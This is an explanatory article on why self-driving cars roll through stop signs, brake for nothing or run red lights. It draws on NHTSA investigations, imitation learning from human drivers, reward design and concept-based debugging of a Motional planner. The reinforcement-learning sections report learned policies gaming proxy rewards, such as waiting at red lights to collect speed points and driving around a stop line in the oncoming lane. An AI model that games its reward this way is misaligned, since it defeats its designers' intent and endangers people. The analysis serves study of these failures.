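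If any condition for a rolling stop was not met, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and an over-the-air update disabled the function.

The cause is *stated by the developer*, and unusually firmly, because Tesla gave it in a formal filing. Engineers designed the cars to make rolling stops, so this was not a learned fault. Tesla also reported that it knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the function in its 15 months of use. That is weak evidence of safety, because Tesla did not report how many rolling stops the cars had made, and the early test group was small.

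Tesla's software still had trouble at stop signs after the company disabled the function. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because FSD might fail to stop completely at stop signs or respond poorly to changes in the speed limit (Fortune, 2023). Hand-written code still made many of the driving decisions in that generation of the software, so copying from human drivers is not the obvious explanation for these faults.

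### A planner trained on what people do

The next generation, version 12, depended far more on imitation. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Tesla's chief executive, quoted in *From Elon Musk, the book* (Greenspun, 2023), the new planner learned this way, whereas engineers had written the older version's rules, such as "stop when the light is red", in hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

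Musk demonstrated version 12 in a livestream from Palo Alto in August 2023. According to Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X*, Musk said the software was "just doing what people do", and it contained no line of code telling the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed down but drove over the painted line without stopping (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*).

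The well-known figure for how few human drivers stop completely comes from the same drive. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk put the share at barely 5% and that his companion corrected him to 0.5%. Kothari attributes the 0.5% to Elluswamy, who was citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

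The two accounts differ on what Tesla counted. Kothari says that 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, which suggests that about one stop in 200 is complete. Notebookcheck reports that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs, which could describe much more careful driving. If every driver had an independent 90% chance of stopping fully at each sign, only about 0.5% would stop fully at all of the first 50 signs (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Nine in ten stops in those drivers' data would be complete, so a planner trained on it would be unlikely to learn to roll through stop signs.

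Musk attributes the planner's tendency to roll through stops to imitation of human drivers. That cause is only inferred for the particular stop in the livestream. The inference is plausible because the car slowed as a person would, but nobody outside Tesla has tested it by changing the share of complete stops in the training data.

### How Tesla chose its examples

Tesla trained on human driving only where people "handled a situation well", according to Shroff, an engineer whom Isaacson interviewed. Musk told the people grading the videos, many of whom worked in Buffalo, New York, to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The planner project had analysed 10 million video frames by early 2023. According to the passages that Greenspun quotes, the network worked poorly until it had learned from at least a million clips, and became really good after a million and a half.

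Grading of this kind should remove drivers who swerve or brake late, but it is less likely to remove a habit that passengers don't mind. A smooth roll through an empty junction might well earn five stars, so passenger satisfaction is a poor proxy for lawful driving at stop signs. If only one stop in 200 is complete, stricter grading that rejects every rolling stop would discard 99.5% of the recordings made at stop signs.

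Tesla therefore had to treat stop signs separately, and Musk's remark about special training suggests that it did. He did not explain whether that meant collecting more examples of complete stops, showing the same ones repeatedly or giving them extra weight, but all three have much the same effect on training.

### One complete stop in 200

On the stricter reading of the figure, 199 drivers roll past the sign for every one who stops. If all 199 pass it at 4 mph, policies that learn correctly from these examples can still behave differently, depending on how they turn examples into an action. A policy trained to minimise the squared difference in speed predicts the average, 3.98 mph. A policy that picks the most common action rolls every time. One that picks actions at random, in proportion to how often people choose them, stops fully once in 200 visits on average.

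Reweighting multiplies the error on each complete stop by a number w, so that a mistake there costs more. If complete stops make up a share p of the recordings and engineers want them to make up a share q of the training signal, the weight is

w = (1 − p)/p × q/(1 − q).

If complete stops make up 0.5% of the examples (p = 0.005) and should carry half the total weight (q = 0.5), each one needs a weight w of 199, so it counts as much as 199 rolling stops. Raising their share of the total weight to 99% requires a weight of 19,701.

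| How the policy chooses | No extra weight | Weight 199 | Weight 19,701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 3.98 mph | 2 mph | 0.04 mph |
| Most common action | always rolls | tie | always stops |
| At random, in proportion | stops 1 time in 200 | stops 1 time in 2 | stops 99 times in 100 |

Half of the training signal is not enough to produce a full stop. The averaging policy still rolls through, but at a slower speed that none of the recorded drivers used.

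A second difficulty is that people who stop completely usually have a reason besides the sign. Suppose Tesla had 10,000 recorded approaches to stop signs, 1,000 of them with another road user near the junction. Of the 50 complete stops, 45 were made with someone nearby and five at empty junctions. If each complete stop is given a weight of 199, complete stops make up half of the signal overall, but 90% of it when somebody is nearby and only 10% when the junction is empty. A policy that follows the more heavily weighted action will stop for other road users and roll through empty junctions.

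The learned policy decides whether to stop based on the presence of other road users instead of the stop sign. Tesla programmed roughly the same behaviour in 2020 and later recalled it, but nobody wrote down the conditions under which this policy stops.

To balance rolling and complete stops at empty junctions, engineers would have to give each of the five recordings of complete stops a weight of 1,799. Those five drives would then supply half of the training signal at empty junctions, and if three of the drivers had stopped because of a parked police car, the policy might learn to stop for police cars. New recordings of complete stops at many empty junctions would be a much better remedy, because they would add variety that extra weight doesn't. Tesla could ask employees to record them or produce them in a simulator. Engineers can also leave the policy alone and override it with a hand-written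 rule.

An open-loop test would score the planner worse after either repair. A planner that waits at the line for two seconds falls about 3.6 metres behind a recorded car rolling at 4 mph, and that distance counts as error in 199 cases out of 200. The tester needs to send the car to empty junctions in a closed-loop test and measure its lowest speed. Repeating the approach with the sign removed would show whether the sign made the car stop.

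### Teslas that pass red lights

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into more dangerous faults. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of the reports, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

For red lights, the agency had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports that Tesla had filed under a standing order. In at least some of these incidents, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive into the junction while the light was still red. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

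It is tempting to connect these reports with a planner that copies people, but the agency has not done so. At least three explanations would fit a car that stops at a red light and then goes:

- The software may misread the signal, for instance by taking a green arrow for the next lane as its own. Some of the complaints do allege that the car failed to detect or display the signal correctly.
- Stored map data may assign the wrong signal to the lane. Repeated incidents at one junction fit this explanation well, although an unusual arrangement of lights would also produce them.
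- The planner may have learned a poor cue from its examples. Drivers in most of the United States may turn right on red after stopping, so the recordings probably contain many cars that stop at a red light and lawfully move off. A planner could confuse that situation with one in which it has to wait.

The third explanation would make these incidents learned behaviour, but it is a conjecture that no published test supports. Version 12 nearly ran a red light during Musk's livestream before he intervened. That incident doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because the car's behaviour would look the same under each.

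By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For every crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the system had classified the signal, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and the car's planned action. If the system classified a red light as red but still planned to drive on, that would suggest a fault in the planner, whereas classifying it as green would suggest a fault in perception or the map.

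Even a complete timeline would not show what part training played, because only Tesla can change the suspect examples, retrain the planner and replay the same approaches. The agency asked Tesla to assess the causes and describe every relevant software change by 19 January 2026.

The red-light investigation was still unresolved in October 2026. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) includes the red-light reports among the regulatory questions facing Tesla, and the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists no step after the investigation opened. NHTSA upgraded a separate FSD investigation in March 2026, which concerns how the system handles glare, dust and other poor visibility. The red-light case has not led to a recall, and no public document in it establishes a learned cause.

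### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars also began to drive more like the people around them. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that the company's taxis in San Francisco had become noticeably more assertive. A Waymo product manager said the company had wanted this change because it needed its cars to drive more confidently to expand its service in such a busy city.

By that account, the assertiveness was intended, like the honking at reversing vehicles, so it is a poor example of a habit learned accidentally from the recordings. Engineers can make a car more assertive by changing a hand-written threshold, choosing bolder drivers as examples or adjusting a reward, and a passenger could not tell which method they had used. Only the general style was intended, so if a more assertive car breaks a traffic rule, somebody still has to find out whether the same change caused the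 violation.

### Surrounding traffic or the letter of the law

The main argument for matching other drivers, which appears in Waymo's explanation, is that people on the road predict one another partly from custom, so a car that hesitates where everyone else goes can hold up traffic or surprise the driver behind. Obeying every traffic rule can also leave a car stuck. If a delivery van blocks the lane beside a double yellow line, a car that never crosses the line will stay behind the van, whereas a person will usually wait for a gap and drive around it.

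NHTSA has acknowledged driving customs to some extent. In the 2023 recall, it warned that some FSD manoeuvres might infringe "local traffic laws or customs", as quoted by Fortune (2023). Citing Isaacson's biography, the Tesla news site Teslarati reported that US safety officials were studying whether to allow self-driving cars to copy human behaviour that does not strictly follow the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

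However, the agency has supported the legal requirement to stop completely. It accepted a recall of the programmed rolling stop, although Tesla knew of no resulting crashes, because entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla's seven conditions were a serious attempt to limit that risk, but two of them required the software to detect every relevant road user. A complete stop gives the car, and anyone it has missed, more time to react. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 metres every second, which at many crosswalks is more than the margin for error when a child steps out from behind a parked car.

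Speed limits raise the same dispute, since many people drive slightly above them. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) reports a fleet of about 1,000 cars and four incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If the allegation is correct, the cars may have copied drivers who speed, or they may have failed to recognise that the lower limit was in force. Either way, few people would defend matching the speed of traffic in an active school zone, or passing a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars have done.

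The case for following custom over the rule is strongest where breaking the rule demonstrably prevents a conflict, as with the blocked lane. A rolling stop saves a few seconds. The 0.5% figure doesn't strengthen the case for allowing it, because it measures how common the habit is, not how often it leads to a crash. Recordings of ordinary driving are a poor guide to that risk, since a driver can roll through thousands of empty junctions before reaching one with a cyclist he fails to see.

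A rolling stop that engineers wrote into the software is also easier to examine and remove than one learned from human drivers. NHTSA could discuss the rolling stop's operating limits with Tesla because engineers had chosen them, and Tesla could remove the function in a single update. A planner that learned the habit from video has no such list of conditions, so its developer has to find out by testing when the car rolls, then change the training examples or add a rule, and test again.

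## Rewards that pay for the wrong driving

A company can avoid copying people's habits by training a policy with reinforcement learning instead of recordings of human driving. A formula called the reward gives the policy points at each moment of simulated driving. The total serves as the proxy for good driving, and training makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely.

### A crash every 1.1 kilometres

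Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre driven and deducts 1,000 points per crash. A car that crashes every 1.1 km earns 1,100 points between crashes and loses 1,000 at each one, a net gain of 100. It therefore scores higher than a parked car, which earns nothing. The two would score the same if the moving car crashed once per kilometre.

People crash far less often. NHTSA estimates that the average American crashes once every 500,000 miles, or about 805,000 km (Fortune, 2026). Tesla's figure for minor collisions is one every 229,000 miles. At NHTSA's rate, the crash penalty would have to be about 805 million points to cancel the reward earned between crashes.

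This need not produce a reckless car, because a car that covers the same distance without crashing scores higher. But reckless driving can score higher when safe driving is slower. In an hour, a car that drives at 30 km/h and never crashes scores 30,000 points. A car that drives at 50 km/h, crashes every 10 km and carries on gets 50,000 points for distance and loses 5,000 for crashes, which leaves 45,000. If the first crash ends the run, however, the faster car scores only 9,000 points, fewer than the careful car.

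### Nine published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in depth, mostly with help from the original researchers. They propose eight checks for a reward:

1. Does it include hints about how to drive, in addition to measuring results?
2. Does it rank two drives differently from the way people would?
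3. At what crash rate does driving score the same as parking, and would people accept that rate?
4. Do trained policies repeat some bad behaviour that earns points?
5. Is a result that people care about, such as passenger comfort, missing?
6. Does it count the same result twice?
7. Did the designers adjust it by trial and error until a policy drove well?
8. Does the published description leave anything out, such as when a run ends?

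A failure on checks 1 to 4 means that the reward is flawed, while a failure on the others is a warning.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards. The crash scored higher in seven of those nine. The table shows three of the seven and one reward that correctly gave the parked car the higher score.

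| What the reward mainly measures | Crash halfway | Parked | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (CARLA's original reward) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed on a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Closeness to a desired speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Getting across a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The junction reward also shows how the third check works. The parked car loses a point because the reward deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, up to a limit of 20 seconds. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking score the same when

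0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 km. The other reward that passed the second check breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km. The remaining seven have no such point, because a car that crashed halfway on every trip would still outscore a parked one.

Knox and colleagues compared these rates with an estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would score as well by driving as by staying parked. The comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, the researchers had to assume some route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. These problems are unlikely to account for a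 factor of 2,000.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. A new policy that crashes every 50 metres earns 50 points and loses 1,000 per crash, so it may learn to stay parked and never improve. With a penalty of 10, it still has a net gain of 40 points per crash and keeps driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives fairly well.

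### Small bonuses for good style

Researchers also commonly add small bonuses and penalties for driving style to help software that is just starting to learn. They call this reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Some rewards gave points for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, while others deducted points for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or having the turn signal on.

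Each of these is another proxy. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the racing game, the cars failed to take the fastest line partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track. In a well-known failure outside these publications, a car drives in circles and collects points for progress on every lap. Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving research, perhaps because the designers had already removed such loopholes by trial and error, the method used by all eight teams that described their design process.

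Roach, a widely used driving program for the CARLA simulator, earns reward for matching a desired speed, which hand-written rules set to zero at a red light. When Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach in *CaRL*, it sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

A policy that is still learning can earn more reward by never moving than by trying to drive. Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10, and a car earns up to 1 point per second for having the right speed. A car that never moves has the right speed while the light is red, so it earns 50 points out of 60. A beginner that drives but often misses the right speed might earn 40, and it may also crash. Waiting is the better choice until the policy can drive well enough to earn more than 50.

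Many of the retrained policies eventually stopped waiting, but the final ones still slowed down when approaching green lights, presumably to catch the next red. The cause is only inferred, since Jaeger and colleagues did not retrain Roach with shorter red lights, but the inference is strong because the reward formula is public and gives points for standing at a red light.

### Points only for completing the route

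Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's reward with one based on how much of the route the car completes:

reward at each moment = percentage of the route completed in that moment × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors are 1 when the car drives properly and lower when, for example, it exceeds the speed limit. A collision or another serious fault ends the run. T is an extra deduction at the end of the run, and is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't collect points indefinitely by waiting.

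This reward still fails the parked-car comparison, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns none. With a tenth of the route left, a car that gives up gains nothing more, while one that continues gains 10 points if it finishes and loses 1 if it crashes at once. Continuing has the higher expected reward unless the chance of a crash exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The reward does encourage the car to wait a few seconds when that would avoid a crash, because crashing forfeits the points for the rest of the route, but it gives the car almost no reason to abandon a trip that has become too dangerous.

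The resulting planner, CaRL, had a driving score of 64 on difficult CARLA routes, compared with 22 for Roach and 62 for a planner trained by imitation. A planner with hand-written rules scored 73, but it had advance information about each dangerous situation. On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded city traffic, CaRL scored 90.6 out of 100 when the other cars reacted to it. The best earlier planner that relied on learning alone scored 7.9 points lower, and a rule-based planner scored 92.1.

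The simpler reward accounts for only part of CaRL's gain over Roach, because CaRL also trained on 30 times as much driving. With equal amounts of driving and the best settings for each, the new reward scored 38 and Roach's 34, a small difference given how much results varied between training runs. The new reward helped more when each update to the policy used four times as much driving, a step towards training on many simulators at once. With that change, the score with the new reward rose from 21 to 38, while the score with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 and many of its cars hardly drove.

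CaRL still missed motorway exits, and other cars ran into the back of it when a third car jumped a red light. The nuPlan simulation continues after the car has finished its route and can earn no more points, so the researchers added a small bonus for every moment the car survived. This bonus also rewards standing still, but CaRL completed over 90% of its nuPlan routes, so it had not learned to just stand still. All these tests gave the planner the true positions of other road users, and nobody has shown that it works in a real car.

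### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In self-play, the same policy controls every car in the simulator, so the traffic improves along with the learner. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way for 1.6 billion km in the GIGAFLOW simulator. The reward gives points for reaching a goal and staying aligned with the lane, and deducts them for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. It still contains bonuses for driving style, although its designers call it minimalistic.

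Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. The variation is deliberate because the policy has to cope with drivers whose intentions it can't observe.

One policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In a longer test it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, nearly four times NHTSA's figure for human drivers. But the policy drove among copies of itself in a simulator, so this is weak evidence that it would be safer than a person on a real street.

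Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their policies were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on much less simulated driving. On one set of CARLA routes, the policy they studied more scored 29, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW's.

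The Tartu reward deducts points when a car crosses the stop line at a red light. The line covers only the lane that enters the junction, and some cars learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. In most of the others, the car had already passed the line when the light turned red, which CARLA also penalises. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red, but have not reported a test of it. GIGAFLOW's policy committed very few red-light violations with what seems to have been a similar reward, and they could not explain the difference.

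Their policy also rolled through stop signs, though it was never shown a human driver doing so. The reward contained no penalty for passing a stop line, because most of the lines on the Tartu map belong to yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In another 14%, its failure to stop created a dangerous situation. A counterfactual test supports the explanation that the policy ignored the lines. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, then hid the line and repeated them. Hiding the line changed which car gave way in only one encounter.

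Without a reward for courtesy to pedestrians, the policy stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of the test scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it usually drove behind them without stopping, which avoids a collision but which few pedestrians would like.

Adding recordings of human driving to the training data may reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of test scenes without human data and 16.8% with half an hour of it. Three hours helped less (21.8%). Adding more maps helped much more. A policy trained on 50,000 maps without human data caused collisions in only 3.8% of scenes.

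### What companies disclose

In describing its safety methods, Waymo mentions strong feedback signals for reinforcement learning and for its critic, an automated judge of driving. Waymo (2026) adds that the runtime check in its cars incorporates "techniques like Reinforcement Learning", so part of that check also seems to have been trained. If the planner and the check learned from the same flawed reward, the check could accept the planner's mistakes.

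A job-board copy of Waymo's advertisement for a *2026 Summer Intern, PhD, Software Engineer, DUE* says the intern's tasks include designing new reward functions and looking for "potential instances of reward hacking", the usual term for raising a score in an unwanted way. This suggests that Waymo expects the problem to arise in its simulator, but it is not evidence that any of its robotaxis has such a fault.

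Plus (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, promotes self-play and claims that cooperative driving emerges from it without special instruction. The failures in Tartu are a reason to ask for test results before accepting that claim. Tesla's *Article 39* still describes the company's supervised system as a network that learns to imitate safe human driving, while 32cars.ru's *Tesla outlines 2026 FSD* reports that Musk planned to add reinforcement learning in 2026.

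None of the three companies is known to have published its reward formula. The parked-car comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but outsiders can't do it without that formula.

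## Finding out why a Motional test car stopped for nothing

Phantom braking is hard braking or stopping with no hazard present. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former safety adviser at NHTSA, reports it in self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems from many makers and calls its cause a mystery. A passenger can't tell whether a car braked because its cameras misread a shadow, because its software wrongly predicted that another car would turn, or because its planner had learned to stop at a cue that merely accompanied a hazard in training.

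Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional have published the best-documented search inside a real car's learned planner for the cause of an unwanted behaviour. They rebuilt the planner's last stage so that its decisions depended on named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and monitored those concepts while the car drove.

### 25,900 incidents and no published cause

In February 2022, after more than 300 complaints, NHTSA began investigating Tesla cars that slowed suddenly while cruise control or a more advanced assistance system was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars. The closing report of 29 June 2026, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and 25,900 incidents.

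Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. That ranges from gentle braking (10 mph over three seconds, or about 1.5 m/s²) to close to the hardest stop most cars can make on a dry road (20 mph in one second, or about 8.9 m/s²). Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions.

The total is one reported incident for every 27 cars over more than four years, but it doesn't reliably show how often the cars braked for nothing. Many drivers never report such an event, and reports rose whenever the subject was in the news. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, which may explain the decline, but drivers may also have stopped bothering to complain.

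NHTSA noted that many incidents happened in sunshine with shadows on the road, and that some patterns in Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The two may be related, since a car without radar has one fewer way to check whether a dark patch is solid. But the agency reported no experiment on either, so the cause is only inferred, and no source shows that a planner learned to brake for shadows. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

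Some robotaxis that braked unexpectedly were involved in crashes. NHTSA analysed 7,632 hard-braking events involving Cruise robotaxis and found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The agency selected the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the car had a good reason to brake, so the total is not a count of phantom braking.

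Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024. According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, the software update improved perception, prediction and planning. Changing all three may have been the right repair, but it means outsiders can't tell which stage was at fault. The fault in a June 2022 Cruise crash was more specific. According to IEEE Spectrum, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn because it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so, and the oncoming car hit it.

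Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also named two situations in which its cars might brake hard. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, and its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists four crashes in all. In the recall notice for 258 vehicles, NHTSA (2025) explains that a Zoox car might brake hard when a motorcyclist rapidly approached from behind, which is when braking is most likely to cause a collision. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes the other situation, in which a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the car's traffic light had just turned green.

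A real person was nearby in both situations, so the car was overreacting to something it had detected. Zoox finished updating its driverless fleet in November 2024, four months before it reported the recall. The triggers are *stated by the developer*, but Zoox did not disclose whether engineers wrote the cautious response or the software learned it.

### Whiplash without a crash

Hard braking can hurt the people inside a car even when nothing hits it. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* gives the total as at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025.

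Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025, most of them from aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* adds that the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

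These records are incomplete because OSHA requires companies to report only some injuries. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the count can't show whether the software was getting worse. The count also includes injuries that weren't caused by phantom braking. In one of the Waymo cases that SlashGear describes, the car braked for real children.

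The injuries suggest that the number of collisions, which NHTSA partly relied on in the Tesla case, understates the harm. They also show why a developer needs to know the cause of each stop. A test driver can report that the car braked for no visible reason, but engineers can't fix the planner from that report alone.

### A score for human likeness

The planner in the Motional study compares possible paths and picks the one that looks most like human driving. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe how it works. Perception software first supplies a description of the scene, s, which includes the road users, the map and the route. The planner then takes four steps:

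1. A path generator, G, proposes candidate paths τ₁, τ₂ and so on up to τₖ.
2. A scene encoder, H, condenses the scene into a list of numbers, h = H(s).
3. Another encoder, E, combines this list with each candidate path: zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer, R, turns each result into a score: rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

The car follows the path with the highest score. The planner repeats this process as the scene changes.

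The researchers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that ranks the human's recorded path above the alternatives. This avoids the badly chosen penalties of hand-written rewards, but it leaves no formula for an engineer to read. If the planner chooses a path that stops the car, the engineer can see the path's score and the unlabelled numbers that produced it, but not what in the scene favoured stopping.

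### Putting the explanation inside the decision

To make the score readable, Kenny and colleagues replaced the reward layer with two new layers and called the result CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. A concept classifier, C, estimates how well the scene and the candidate path match types of driving situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R′, then computes the score from those estimates alone:

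cᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The car again follows the path with the highest score. A screen inside the car shows the concept values for the chosen path as percentages.

In an invented and much simplified example, the reward layer scores each path as twice its value for "approaching stopped vehicle" plus its value for "clear road". A path that stops has values of 0.7 and 0.1, so it scores 1.5. A path that carries on has values of 0.2 and 0.7, so it scores 1.1, and the car stops. If the first path's value for "approaching stopped vehicle" were 0.3, it would score only 0.7 and the car would carry on. The displayed value therefore helps cause the stop, whereas a separate program that watched the car and wrote captions could get every caption wrong without changing how the car drove.

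During training, the researchers kept G, H and E fixed. They trained the concept classifier on scenes labelled by type of situation, and trained the new reward layer to choose the same path as the original planner. In closed-loop tests on the nuPlan simulator, the two versions' driving scores differed by less than 1%. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in a nuPlan competition but somewhat weak at starting from a standstill, so the researchers had faults to investigate.

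### Stopping near parked cars

Kenny and colleagues tested the planner in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher on board.

At one spot, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars beside the lane. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car drove off.

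This evidence is weaker than it seems. The team tested a variant of CW-Net whose concepts ran alongside the original score without affecting it, so the value on the screen could not have caused the stop. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the pick-up zone and everything else around it. If the team had driven the parked cars away and left the test car where it was, a restart would have been much better evidence that those cars caused the stop. The explanation is plausible, but the cause is only inferred.

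### Stopping beside a cone, with and without the cone

Elsewhere on the course, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, even though no vehicle was ahead.

The researchers removed the cone and drove the same stretch again. The car stopped at the same place, and the concept value and the speed rose and fell almost as before. After aligning the two drives in time, they measured a difference of 1.12 between the concept curves and 1.6 between the speed curves. The average for randomly chosen events was more than 200.

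This counterfactual test shows convincingly that the car would have stopped without the cone, so by the grades used for the other cases, that finding is *shown by intervention*. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the scene to training examples of stopped vehicles, in which stopping is the right response. The concept values fed into the score in this test, so the match very probably contributed to the stop. But nobody identified the feature of that stretch of road that produced the false match. That feature would be the proxy, if there was one.

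CW-Net makes two further tests possible. An engineer could replay the recorded scene with the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" held at zero and see whether the planner chooses a different path. To find what raised the value, the engineer could then delete objects from the scene one at a time, as CADET does, and see which deletion lowers it. If none does, the cause may lie in the map or the route.

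*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the study, claims that the explanation helped the researchers eventually fix the fault. It does not describe the fix or report another drive past the same spot.

### The cyclist the planner ignored

The team also tested how the car responded to a cyclist who was crossing, swaying or standing still. The safety driver switched on self-driving during the approach, at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time in the initial tests.

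Meanwhile, the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The low value alone didn't prove that the planner failed to respond to cyclists, because the classifier might have been bad at recognising them. A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be careful, because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, even though the perception software had detected him. The car stopped only because separate hand-written rules overruled the planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes this as an emergency procedure that took over when the car got too close.

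The cause of this fault is *stated by the developer*. It is better established than the causes in the other two tests, because the engineers could inspect the planner's inputs and compare its chosen path with what the car actually did. Unlike faults that come from a misleading cue, this one can be explained without a proxy, because the planner never properly received the information it ignored. Kenny and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their paper that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, but adding more would hardly help while the input is missing.

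### A working backup can hide a broken planner

Anyone watching only the car would have recorded a series of passed tests, because the backup worked and made the planner appear to work too.

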